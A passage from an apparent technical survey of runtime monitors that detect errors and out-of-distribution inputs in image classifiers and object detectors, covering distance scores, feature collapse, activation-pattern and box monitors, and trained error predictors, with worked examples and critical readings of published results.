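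d(p, c) = √(Σ_i (p_i − c_i)²)

Their threshold for each class is the smallest distance at which they found an error, and they expect every output below it to be correct. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, only 4 of 9,838 correct test outputs lay at or beyond the threshold.

This separation is less impressive than it looks, because they measured each error from the centroid of the correct digit, and a monitor cannot know the correct digit during operation. An error gives the correct class a softmax value of at most 0.5, so it must lie at least √0.5 ≈ 0.707 from the point where that class has a value of 1. The smallest distances they found for errors in the training data were between 0.685 and 0.725. Any classifier whose centroids lie near these points, where the correct class has a value of 1, would produce much the same threshold.

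*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, Garcez and Weyde, 2025) uses distances that a monitor could compute, but the distances for correct and incorrect outputs overlap much more. The DNN made 926 errors on 60,000 training images of digits. A threshold of 0.3 removed 588 of these errors along with 1,093 correct outputs. Tightening it to 0.05 removed 839 errors and 4,105 correct outputs, leaving 87 errors very close to a centroid. Results could be worse on images the DNN was not trained on.

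The distance also provides little information beyond the largest softmax value, p. With ten classes and a centroid at the point where one class has a value of 1, the distance is always between 1.05 × (1 − p) and 1.41 × (1 − p). A threshold of 0.05 is then roughly equivalent to requiring p to be at least 0.96, so the method is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, as softmax is.

### Training features for comparison

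A triplet network learns features whose Euclidean distance is meant to reflect similarity. During training, three copies of a DNN with identical weights process three inputs: an anchor, another input of the same class, and one of a different class. If their feature vectors are r, r⁺ and r⁻, the quantity to minimise is

L = max(d(r, r⁺) − d(r, r⁻) + m, 0)

where m is a chosen margin. With m = 1 and distances of 0.8 to the same class and 1.2 to the other, L is 0.6, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Once the distances are 0.5 and 1.6, L is zero and this triplet has no further effect. Random triplets soon reach that point, so developers search for hard ones, such as those in which the input from the other class is closer to the anchor.

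A siamese network uses pairs instead. It minimises the distance d for two inputs of the same class, and max(0, m − d) for two inputs of different classes.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos compared these features with those of an ordinary classifier on three tasks. A robot with 24 ultrasound sensors chose one of four movements, a speech classifier identified which of five political leaders was speaking in one-second recordings, and an image classifier recognised German traffic signs. For each possible label, they computed one of several scores. The k-nearest-neighbour score is the number of nearest neighbours in the training data that have a different label. The centroid score is the distance to the mean of that label's class divided by the distance to the nearest other class mean, so it is 0.25 if those distances are 1 and 4.

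They then used conformal p-values, a form of calibration, to decide which labels to keep for each input. They set the limit so that they kept at most one label for each calibration input. The table gives the percentage of test inputs whose correct label was not kept.

| Features | Robot: neighbours | Robot: centroid | Speech: neighbours | Speech: centroid | Signs: neighbours | Signs: centroid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
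| Raw input | 22.3 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 71.7 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 7.9 | 16.1 | 3.1 | 14.6 | 1.1 | 19.4 |
| Triplet network | 9.2 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Siamese network | 6.6 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Learned features gave better results than the raw input in every case. The special training greatly improved the centroid score, so this combination is useful when there is no room to store examples. But for speech and traffic signs, using neighbours in the features of an ordinary classifier gave the best result. The traffic sign data includes series of photographs of the same sign taken as a car approached. If such a series was split between training and test data, the neighbour results would overstate performance on an unfamiliar road.

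### When unusual inputs get ordinary features

A DNN is not trained to keep information that does not help separate its classes. Suppose no training image shows an aircraft parked on the runway. The DNN can then compute nearly the same features for such an image as for an empty runway. The image's distance from the training features will be small, whichever formula the monitor uses. This is called feature collapse, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that it makes OOD detection from late layers impossible.

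Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a two-dimensional example in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a DNN to separate two clouds of points, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The DNN mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point far from both clouds landed on top of one of them.

They found the same problem with photographs. Their monitor used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training data. In one design without protection against collapse, the monitor distinguished ordinary photographs from house numbers with an AUC of 0.498, no better than guessing, although the DNN was 93.6% accurate. With protection, the AUC was 0.959. The protected version also used a different type of DNN, so the protection may not account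 for the whole gain. The collapse may be worse here than in an ordinary classifier, because the training objective for this kind of monitor favours it.

Test accuracy does not reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small DNNs that both reached about 99% accuracy, although only one had collapsed features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) argues that collapsed inputs must have the same distances to the class means as familiar ones, so a more direct check is to compare the distances of known OOD inputs with those of familiar inputs. If the two sets of distances do not overlap, none of the tested inputs has collapsed. The check does not cover kinds of input that nobody thought to test.

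The usual protection is a pair of limits on the function h that computes the features:

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit stops different inputs from getting the same features, and the upper limit stops small input changes from causing huge feature changes. Developers approximate the limits with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with spectral normalisation, which restricts how far a layer can stretch distances. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to the residual connections. It also reports that training the DNN to reconstruct its input did not prevent feature collapse. A drawback of the lower limit is that it applies to pixel distance, so it forces the features to change even after a harmless one-pixel shift.

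It is unclear whether clustering each class's features more tightly helps or hurts OOD detection. Sun and colleagues trained one DNN to bring images of the same class together, and the share of OOD images accepted fell from 29% to 11%. But *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that centre loss, a training term that pulls each class towards its mean, makes OOD detection worse. Both findings can be true if some forms of training discard more information than others.

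Even without collapse, an input the network gets wrong can lie close to ones it gets right, as when a highway in haze has features typical of a runway. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the related objection that these methods test whether the features are unusual rather than whether the input is, and argues that some of the resulting mistakes are irreducible.

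### Choosing the layer, k and covariance

Which layer is used can matter more than which formula. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, Lee and colleagues detected 54.5% of house-number images by applying the Mahalanobis score to the last features only. They detected 91.5% with a weighted sum of scores from all layers. Early layers retain more detail, which helps when unfamiliar images differ in texture or style. Most later work uses only the second-to-last layer, although *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports the best results from combining several.

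The best k depends on how many training images are stored. For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that k = 1,000 worked best with all the training images and k = 10 worked best with a random 1% of them. *MahaVar* (2026) also used 1% of the images but chose k = 3 for all its ImageNet classifiers.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate for small projects. With 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from fewer than 2,048 images has no inverse. Even with more than a million images, the shared matrix can fit badly. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this problem to the length of the feature vectors, which varied far more within and between classes than the method assumes. Images with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not.

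The monitor may therefore accept the image from a covered camera lens, because a black or single-coloured image often produces weak activations and so a short feature vector. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with artificial images of this sort and random noise, and counted a test as failed if the monitor accepted at least 10% of its images. On one classifier, the ordinary Mahalanobis score failed 14 tests, but it failed none after they divided each feature vector by its length, as Sun and colleagues do.

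### How the distances compare now

Older comparisons differ on which distance is best. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues accepted 55% of OOD images using neighbours and 87% using the Mahalanobis distance. With a ResNet-50 and a different set of OOD images, Müller and Hein accepted 68% using neighbours and 50% using the Mahalanobis distance.

Their benchmark is much broader, covering 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of OOD images. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each score accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better.

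| Classifier | Largest softmax value | Neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA02-L14 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 17.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-L16 | 40.2 | 50.6 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained to group classes | 54.0 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

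The normalised Mahalanobis distance is the best default of these. On 30 of the 44 classifiers, it accepted the smallest share of OOD images of any method tested, and normalising made the result worse on only three. Results differ more between classifiers than the average scores do between methods, so engineers need to repeat the comparison on their own DNN. Even at the best average rate, the monitor accepted about a third of the OOD images.

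The benchmark also does not measure how many errors a monitor catches on familiar images. The 44 classifiers misclassified 15.6% of these images on average. A monitor that accepts 95% of familiar images would still accept errors on 10.6% of all familiar images, even if the 5% it rejected were all misclassified.

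## Checking internal activations against recorded patterns

Other monitors record how a DNN's neurons respond to trusted data, usually training images that the DNN classifies correctly, and check whether the response to a new input fits the record. Like distance methods, these monitors need no examples of errors. The main design choices are what to record about each neuron and how much deviation to tolerate.

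### Recording which neurons are on

The simplest record shows only whether each neuron is on, meaning its activation after the ReLU is above zero. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store these on/off patterns separately for each class, using only the training images that the DNN classified correctly. During operation, the monitor rejects an output if the new input's pattern isn't among those stored for the predicted class.

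An exact match is a strict requirement, so the monitor can also accept patterns within a Hamming distance γ of a recorded one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. Suppose the monitored layer has eight neurons, and three training images of runways gave the patterns 10100110, 10100100 and 11100110. The DNN labels two new images "runway":

| New pattern | Distances to the three recorded patterns | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
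| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11100100 | 2, 1, 1 | Reject | Accept |
| 00110101 | 4, 3, 5 | Reject | Reject |

Of the 256 possible patterns, the monitor accepts 3 with γ = 0 and 22 with γ = 1.

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that tests one neuron at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains. Building the diagram is harder, and the practical limit is around 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class. In the last hidden layer, that influence is the weight connecting the neuron to the class's logit.

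*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a newer alternative that stores the patterns in an array instead of the diagram. A graphics processor compares the new pattern with all the stored ones in parallel.

### Why an unseen pattern is often harmless

Each additional neuron doubles the number of possible patterns. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 neurons, which have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible patterns. The 60,000 training images could cover at most one in 18 million of them. If the neurons switched on and off at random, the monitor would reject almost every new image.

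Real activations are strongly correlated, and about 92% of the new digits matched a recorded pattern exactly. The monitor flagged the other 7.66%, more than six times the DNN's error rate of 1.19%, so most of the alarms were false. Monitoring more neurons would not have reduced the number of alarms, because if a short pattern is missing from the record, any longer pattern that contains it is missing too.

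Raising γ does reduce them. With γ = 2, each recorded pattern of 40 neurons also covers the 40 patterns that differ from it in one neuron and the 780 that differ in two. Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing γ on calibration data until an alarm is a useful sign of an error. They tried several values on the digits and on German traffic signs:

| Images | γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors |
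| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Alarms become more informative as γ grows, but the monitor also misses more errors. For the digits, multiplying the last two columns and dividing by the error rate gives the share of errors caught, which falls from about 69% with γ = 0 to 37% with γ = 1 and 16% with γ = 2. This calculation does not work for the traffic signs because the error rate covers all 43 signs, while the monitor covered only the stop sign.

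The traffic-sign monitor used 21 neurons, which have only about 2.1 million possible patterns, yet with γ = 0 it flagged a third of the images. This is probably because the training set was too small, with only about 900 images per sign on average.

An alarm from such a monitor means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within distance γ. Cheng and colleagues argue that the monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one because an alarm is always genuine, which is true in this sense. The output can still be correct, as it was for about two thirds of the alarms on digits even with γ = 2.

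### Guaranteeing silence near the training data

Small changes in lighting can push a neuron across its threshold and create an unseen pattern. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem on a laboratory race track, where a DNN computed a vehicle's route from camera images. The solution was to record every pattern that a slightly altered training image could produce:

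1. Choose a limit Δ on how far each input value may change. The limit can also apply to the activations of an earlier layer.
2. For each training image, calculate a lower and an upper bound on every monitored neuron under all changes within that limit.
3. Record the neuron as on if both bounds are above the threshold and as off if neither is. If the threshold lies between them, record that the neuron may be either.

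For example, if a neuron's activation before the ReLU is 0.1 and its bounds are −0.05 and 0.25, the monitor accepts both states. If two of eight neurons are undecided in this way, the monitor accepts four patterns. Unlike a Hamming distance check, which allows any neuron to flip, this method allows only flips that are consistent with the bounds.

The method guarantees that the monitor never raises an alarm for an input if each of its values is within Δ of the corresponding value in a training image. On the race track, the method cut the share of images with false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 30 images per second, that is an average of one false alarm every 27 seconds instead of every 5. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

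The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that accepted every input would also satisfy it. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few alarms at all. Loose bounds could cause this because they leave many neurons undecided.

The same paper extends the record from on/off states to four activation intervals per neuron, each encoded in two bits. This captures more detail, but 40 neurons then have about 1.2 × 10^24 possible patterns. Hamming distance also stops being meaningful, because moving from the interval coded 01 to its neighbour coded 10 changes two bits.

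### Recording ranges in boxes

An on/off pattern does not record the size of an activation, although size affects the softmax values. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead record the range of each neuron's activations. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts an output if the new activations lie inside a box of the predicted class.

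Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four correctly classified runway images gave the activations (1.0, 1.2), (1.4, 1.5), (2.8, 2.9) and (3.2, 3.0). The smallest box containing all four points runs from 1.0 to 3.2 for the first neuron and from 1.2 to 3.0 for the second. It also contains the point (1.2, 2.8), although no training image combined a low first activation with a high second one.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by clustering the activations of each class before drawing the boxes. They add clusters until another one brings little improvement. With two clusters, the example has these boxes:

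| Box | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| B | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.9 to 3.0 |

The point (1.2, 2.8) now lies outside both boxes, so the monitor rejects it. It also rejects (2.1, 2.1), which could easily come from an ordinary runway, and (3.21, 2.95), which narrowly misses box B. Widening every range by 10% extends box B's first range to 3.22, so the monitor accepts the last point.

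Boxes produce more false alarms when there are many neurons and few training images. If a neuron's values are independent draws from the same distribution, a new value falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2 / (n + 1). For d independent neurons, the chance that at least one is out of range is

1 − ((n − 1) / (n + 1))^d

With 84 independent neurons and 500 training images of a class, a new image of that class has a 29% chance of falling outside the box. If clustering splits the training images into five groups of 100, the chance that the new image falls outside its own group's box is 81%. Correlation between neurons lowers these figures, but Henzinger and colleagues had the same difficulty with traffic signs. They had fewer than 1,000 training images per sign, so they had to use coarser clusters and widen the boxes by 10%.

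Their main experiment trained DNNs on some of the classes in an image collection and treated the remaining classes as novel. They compared the boxes with a softmax threshold, which did poorly when the DNN had been trained on only a few classes. They also built boxes from training and test images together, to imitate a complete record. This removed all false alarms on the test images, because a box always contains the data used to build it. More usefully, the larger boxes often detected almost as many novel images as before.

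Boxes also need little computation. The box monitor took about 2 seconds to check 10,000 digits in four layers on a laptop, while checking on/off patterns in one layer took 17 seconds. Building the on/off record for a layer of 84 neurons exhausted 8 GB of memory. More precise shapes called octagons, which also limit pairs of neurons, took 121 seconds, detected fewer novel digits and raised more false alarms than the boxes in four layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes after a preliminary study of more complex shapes, partly because of the computing resources needed to store and search those shapes.

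### Leaving misclassified images out of the record

A box is sensitive to outliers because its sides depend only on the smallest and largest values. Suppose the DNN misclassified one more training image of a runway, with activations of (6.0, 0.5). Including that image would more than triple the area of the single box above, and the monitor would then accept many unfamiliar combinations of activations.

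Guérin and colleagues measured this effect with a box monitor that did not use clustering. They built one version from all training images and another from only those the DNN had classified correctly. They compared the two in 54 tests, which combined two types of DNN with 27 collections of novel, altered or deliberately attacked images.

| Images used to build the boxes | Errors rejected (mean recall) | Rejected outputs that were errors (mean precision) |
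| --- | --- | --- |
| All training images | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified images only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The gain in recall is small but consistent across the tests, with a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. Precision fell slightly, and this drop is also statistically significant, but it is too small to change the rounded mean. For one of the DNNs, the step removes only 127 of 50,000 training images. There is little reason to skip the step, since it has almost no drawbacks.

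The precision would be lower than 0.68 in normal operation. The tests produced many errors by design because they included images from classes the DNN was not trained on, which it always misclassifies. With fewer errors to detect, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

### Letting neurons vote

A box monitor rejects an output if a single neuron is out of range. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues instead require a minimum number of neurons to be within range. For each class and neuron, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations in the training data. A neuron counts as within range if its activation lies between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ, which includes about 95% of values in a normal distribution.

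If 40 neurons were independent, all of them would vote for a familiar input only 13% of the time, so requiring a unanimous vote would reject most correct outputs. Requiring 34 votes would reject only about 0.3% of familiar inputs. Real neurons are not independent, so engineers have to set the threshold from data.

On digits, monitoring the last hidden layer detected 73.5% of novel images, and 6.4% of all alarms were false. Monitoring an earlier layer detected only 44.6%. Combining four layers raised detection to 80.0% and the share of alarms that were false to 9.8%. When Hashemi and colleagues set their monitor to a false-alarm rate similar to that of the boxes, it detected about as many novel images or more on most data, and clearly more on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that both methods sometimes detected too few novel images, or raised too many false alarms, for industrial use.

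Voting makes the monitor less sensitive to one odd neuron, but the monitor still checks each neuron separately. If two neurons normally rise and fall together, it can miss a high value in one and a low value in the other because both are within range. The Mahalanobis distance takes this correlation into account.

### From a count to a confidence value

Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, turn the number of unusual neurons into a value between 0 and 1. They build the record, which they call a signature, from training images that the DNN classified correctly with a softmax value above 0.9. Their simplest version stores the minimum and maximum of each neuron for each class. If η neurons are outside their ranges, the output is

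c = exp(−η · ln 2 / τ) = 2^(−η/τ)

where τ is a parameter set for each class. The value halves with every τ neurons out of range.

In the paper's example, τ is 10. The DNN recognises an ordinary 8 with a softmax value of 0.974, and 2 neurons are out of range, so c is 0.87. It wrongly labels an attacked image as "6" with a softmax value of 0.918, but 63 neurons are out of range, so c is 0.013. The two images differ clearly in c, although their softmax values are nearly the same.

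c is a score in the sense used here, because the formula does not tie it to the share of correct outputs. With τ = 20, the ordinary 8 would get 0.93 instead of 0.87. Rossolini and colleagues use labelled safe and attacked images to choose τ so that a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups well.

A second version divides each neuron's range into 16 or 32 parts and records how often activations from the trusted images fall into each part. An activation in a part that contains 30% of them adds 0.7 to η, and one outside the whole range adds 1. This version did not work better overall than the simple ranges. On digits, the simple ranges accepted 99.1% of safe images and rejected at least 96.8% of each type of attacked image. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, they accepted 89% of safe images and rejected between 81% and 99% of images from the standard attacks that alter the whole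 image.

These results provide little evidence about how well the monitor detects ordinary errors. The DNN classified all the safe test images correctly with softmax values above 0.9, and all the unsafe ones were artificially manipulated. The evaluation left out the roughly 9% of clothing images that the DNN misclassified. It also left out correctly classified images with lower softmax values, which the monitor may be more likely to reject because the signature contains no such images.

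The researchers also designed an attack to keep every neuron within its recorded range, which lowered the detection rate on digits to about 75%. After they added examples of this attack to the calibration data, the rate recovered to between 92% and 95%, but this approach requires knowing the attack in advance.

### Comparing what the layers suggest

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* presents SelfChecker, which finds the class that each layer's activations most resemble and compares these classes with the final output. This comparison can reveal errors because a DNN's middle layers sometimes indicate the correct class when its final output is wrong.

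To do this, it estimates how densely the training images of each class are distributed at a given point in each layer. For a single neuron with training activations x₁ to x_m, the estimate is

f(x) = (1 / (m·h)) · Σ K((x − x_i) / h)

where K is a bell-shaped curve and h sets its width. Suppose runway images gave activations of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, highway images gave 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, and h is 0.2. At a new activation of 1.5, the density is 0.83 for "runway" and 0.62 for "highway", so this layer suggests "runway".

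SelfChecker then compares the class inferred from each layer with the DNN's output and raises an alarm if most of them differ from it. In an example from the paper, a DNN classifies a handwritten 6 as a 1, but the classes inferred from its three layers are 1, 6 and 6, which triggers an alarm. For each predicted class, SelfChecker searches all combinations of layers and uses only the one that best detects errors on calibration data. This selection requires examples of errors, although estimating the densities does not.

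SelfChecker takes a second vote, with its own selection of layers, to choose an alternative class. If that class matches the DNN's original answer, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. In one test on clothing images, this step cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while errors caught fell only from 402 to 376.

Across ten combinations of images and DNNs, SelfChecker caught an average of 60.56% of errors and rejected 2.04% of correct outputs. The averages hide a wide range:

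| Images and DNN | DNN's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, VGG-16 | 1.1% | 74.3% | 0.3% |
| Clothes, ConvNet | 7.9% | 41.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 7.9% | 52.2% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 33.2% | 84.2% | 6.6% |

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the error rate among accepted outputs would fall from 7.9% to about 4.0%. Unlike the experiments with novel classes and attacks, this result is direct evidence about errors on ordinary test images. However, the test images resembled the training data, and the method assumes that inputs in operation will too.

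The alternative class is much less useful than the alarm. Replacing rejected outputs with the alternative class improved accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on data with ten classes and reduced it by about 0.65 points on data with 100 classes.

The researchers also tested SelfChecker on two DNNs that steer a simulated car, after classifying steering errors as normal or anomalous. For one DNN, SelfChecker caught 201 of 203 anomalies, but the reported scores imply that about two thirds of its alarms were false.

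*Prophecy* (2025) also combines evidence from several layers. It uses decision trees to extract rules that link activations to correct or incorrect classifications. For a new input, it counts how many rules of each kind apply and returns "correct" or "incorrect" depending on which count is larger, or "uncertain" if they are tied. It needs examples of errors to learn the rules for incorrect classifications, so it is close to training a second model on those errors.

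### Monitoring object detectors

Most of these experiments use small classifiers, but a car or an aircraft usually needs a DNN that locates objects as well as labelling them. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) lists several monitors for such detectors. One checks neuron activations in PolyYOLO, a fast detector, on street scenes. Another, by Wu and colleagues, applies boxes to Faster R-CNN, another detector. The survey describes Wu and colleagues' monitor as strong at detecting OOD objects on two driving datasets, with minimal added computation.

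Dario and colleagues use a box monitor with a YOLO runway detector. It is the last of three monitors, after one that enforces the ODD and one that checks brightness and other simple image properties. The box monitor reads activations from inside the trained detector, which doesn't need retraining. Only the box monitor has information about how the detector processed the image, so it has the best chance of catching errors on images that look ordinary.

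Detectors can also miss an object entirely, and a monitor that only checks detected objects can't catch this. The survey describes a monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues that looks for missed objects in the activations of laser-based detectors. Earlier layers were more useful to this monitor than the last one, the reverse of what Hashemi and colleagues found for digits.

All these monitors also fail under feature collapse. If the network's activations stay the same when an aircraft is parked on the runway, they still match the recorded patterns, so the monitors don't flag the input.

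## Training a second model to predict the network's errors

Most of the monitors so far compare a new input with a record of trusted data. If developers also have examples of the DNN's errors, they can train a second model to recognise the activations that accompany them. This is supervised introspection, and it has five steps:

1. Train the DNN and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled data kept out of its training, and store its internal activations.
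3. Compare each output with the correct answer and mark it as right or wrong.
4. Train a small model, the error predictor, to predict that mark from the activations.
5. Test the error predictor on further labelled data that neither model was trained on.

The data in step 2 must be new to the DNN because a large DNN makes very few errors on its own training data (127 in 50,000 images in the earlier example). An error predictor trained on those data would have almost no errors to learn from, and the activations would look more clear-cut than they do in operation. The error predictor must then be tested on data not used to train it, because it can memorise which examples the DNN got wrong, just as a DNN can memorise labels.

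Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so all frames from a scene should go into the same set. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) did this with 20-second driving scenes, using 560 to train their monitor, 140 to choose its settings and 150 to test it. However, the 700 scenes not used for testing form the official training part of the dataset, and developers usually train detectors on that part. If this detector was trained on it too, the monitor learned from frames the detector had already fitted. The harm was probably small, because 14.1% of the frames in those scenes contained errors, against 15.3% in the test scenes.

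*MetaErr*, by Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), applies the same method to classifiers, but its error predictor uses only the image, not the activations. To get enough errors, they deliberately trained a weak classifier, which was right on 64.08% of the images in one collection. If a monitor accepts 80% of those images, even a perfect monitor cannot raise accuracy on the accepted images above 64.08 / 80 = 80.1%. The reported accuracy is 80.07% for MetaErr alone, which would make it almost perfect, and 81.10% for MetaErr combined with softmax values, which is impossible. These results are therefore weak evidence.

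### Layer Feature Attention

Layer Feature Attention (LFA), which Keser and Knoll presented in *LFA* (2026), predicts the errors of object detectors that find vehicles and people in camera images. It uses activations from the detector's backbone, the part that computes features. The backbone here is a ResNet-50 whose four stages have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Each channel is a map of activations across the image, which LFA reduces to its average.

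This gives one list of averages per stage. LFA converts the four lists into vectors of equal length and adds a fifth vector, the classification token, to collect the result. An attention step then determines how much each stage contributes:

α_ℓ = exp(q · k_ℓ / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

LFA computes q from the classification token and k_ℓ from the vector for stage ℓ, both of length d. If the scaled products for the four stages are −1, 2, 1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.03, 0.61, 0.22 and 0.14 (leaving out the token's weight on itself). LFA uses these weights to mix information from the stages into the token, and a small network turns the result into a score for "error" or "no error".

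The weights depended on the dataset. On KITTI, a set of driving images from Karlsruhe, the second stage had half the weight. On BDD100K, which covers more varied weather and lighting in the United States, the third stage had about two thirds of the weight. The first stage had almost no weight on either dataset.

Averaging discards the position of each activation and shrinks the effect of small objects. If a distant pedestrian changes the activation at one position in a 40 by 12 map by 2.4, the average changes by only 2.4 / 480 = 0.005.

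Keser and Knoll mark a frame as an error if the detector misses at least one annotated object. An object counts as found if a detection of the same class overlaps it enough: the area shared by the detected and annotated boxes, divided by the total area they cover, must be at least 0.5. A box of the right size shifted sideways by 20% of its width scores 80 / 120 = 0.67, which is enough, while a 40% shift scores 60 / 140 = 0.43, which is too low. False detections do not affect the label, so a frame in which the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there can still count as error-free.

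During training, errors get extra weight because they are rare. If 10% of frames are errors, each one counts nine times as much as an error-free frame. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to an error probability of about 10%, not 50%, so the output can't be read as a probability until developers calibrate it.

### Why the best ranking can miss more errors

Keser and Knoll tested LFA with the detectors Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which produces all its detections in one pass through a transformer. AUROC, called AUC earlier, is here the probability that a randomly chosen error frame gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen error-free one. The table compares LFA with a simpler predictor that uses only the last backbone layer.

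| Images and detector | LFA: AUROC | LFA: error frames missed | Last layer: AUROC | Last layer: error frames missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912 | 21.0% | 0.891 | 6.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 19.9% | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.805 | 13.2% | 0.774 | 33.3% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 3.1% | 0.697 | 4.2% |

LFA has the higher AUROC in every row, but its best AUROC comes with its worst miss rate. Out of 1,000 KITTI frames in which DETR missed an object, LFA would accept 210 and the simpler predictor 60. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a monitor in a car uses only one. Lowering LFA's threshold would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Keser and Knoll do not report false-alarm rates, so it is unclear which predictor would raise fewer false alarms if both missed 6% of errors.

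The figures do imply a minimum false-alarm rate. A monitor ranks every frame it flags above every frame it doesn't, so if it flags a share t of the error frames and a share x of the error-free ones, its AUROC is at least t(1 − x). With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA missed only 3.1% of error frames (t = 0.969), but its AUROC was 0.716, so it must have raised false alarms on at least 26% of error-free frames.

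Keser and Knoll attribute the KITTI result to DETR's accuracy, which they say left few error frames. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the simpler predictor's F1 score of 0.95. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the score refers to error frames, the same inequality implies that more than half of the test frames were error frames.

The benefit of attention is also uncertain. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, replacing attention with a plain average of the four stages lowered the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.820. The last layer alone reached 0.793, so about half of the gain came from using several layers. Without attention, the miss rate rose from 19.9% to 27.8%, and Keser and Knoll conclude that attention is essential for catching errors. But miss rates at a fixed threshold can vary widely between training runs. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained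 their monitor with three different random seeds, it caught 66% of error frames on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

### What counts as an error

Earlier error predictors for object detectors used a different label, based on mean average precision (mAP). This is the average over all classes of a score calculated from the share of objects found and the share of detections that are correct. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, trained an alarm to recognise frames with a low mAP from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last backbone layer. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 on images from the dataset used to train it. A follow-up, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), predicted mAP over a sliding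 window of frames, because judging single frames can raise unnecessary alarms.

*Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) kept the mAP label but gave the error predictor whole activation maps, with the weakest activations set to zero. On BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, the predictor missed 17% of error frames, compared with 35% for the pooled statistics that Rahman and colleagues used. Here too, the method that missed more errors ranked frames better, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.768.

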